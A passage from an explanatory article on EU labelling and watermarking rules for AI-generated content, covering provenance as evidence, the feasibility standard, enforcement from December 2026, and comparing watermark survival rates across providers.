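Defenders argue that no single mark has to stop deception on its own. AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* describes provenance as an "evidentiary layer" that other protections can build on. It argues that as more cameras sign what they record, fabricated material with missing or suspicious provenance will attract more scrutiny. This could eventually happen in places like courts and newsrooms, which can ask for original files. Social media platforms would first have to stop discarding provenance records.

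Lawmakers asked only for what is feasible, which is the defenders' best legal argument. Nobody could have complied with a law that required an unremovable watermark. But without published numbers, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has reached the technical limit or made little effort. Regulators could keep the flexible standard and still require each company to publish survival and false positive rates for the same set of edits.

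### Enforcement by December 2026

The EU rule has very little enforcement history to judge it by. Systems on the market before August, including many of the most widely used generators, did not have to comply until December 2, 2026.

National authorities will handle most enforcement, but the European Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the system and its underlying model, as with ChatGPT and Gemini. The Commission says anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so a newsroom could submit a test like Indicator's as evidence. Without a numerical standard, the authority would have to decide whether, say, a 45% survival rate after cropping was the best a company could feasibly achieve.

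Under the European Commission's Code, companies would use their internal benchmarks only until recognised ones emerge, in particular ones endorsed by the AI Office. Until then, comparing a company's results with its best competitor's is probably the most practical way to judge what is feasible. In DeepMind's image tests, for example, the strongest watermark survived nearly all spatial edits and the weakest survived only 15%, so a provider with results near the low end would find it hard to argue that nothing better was possible.
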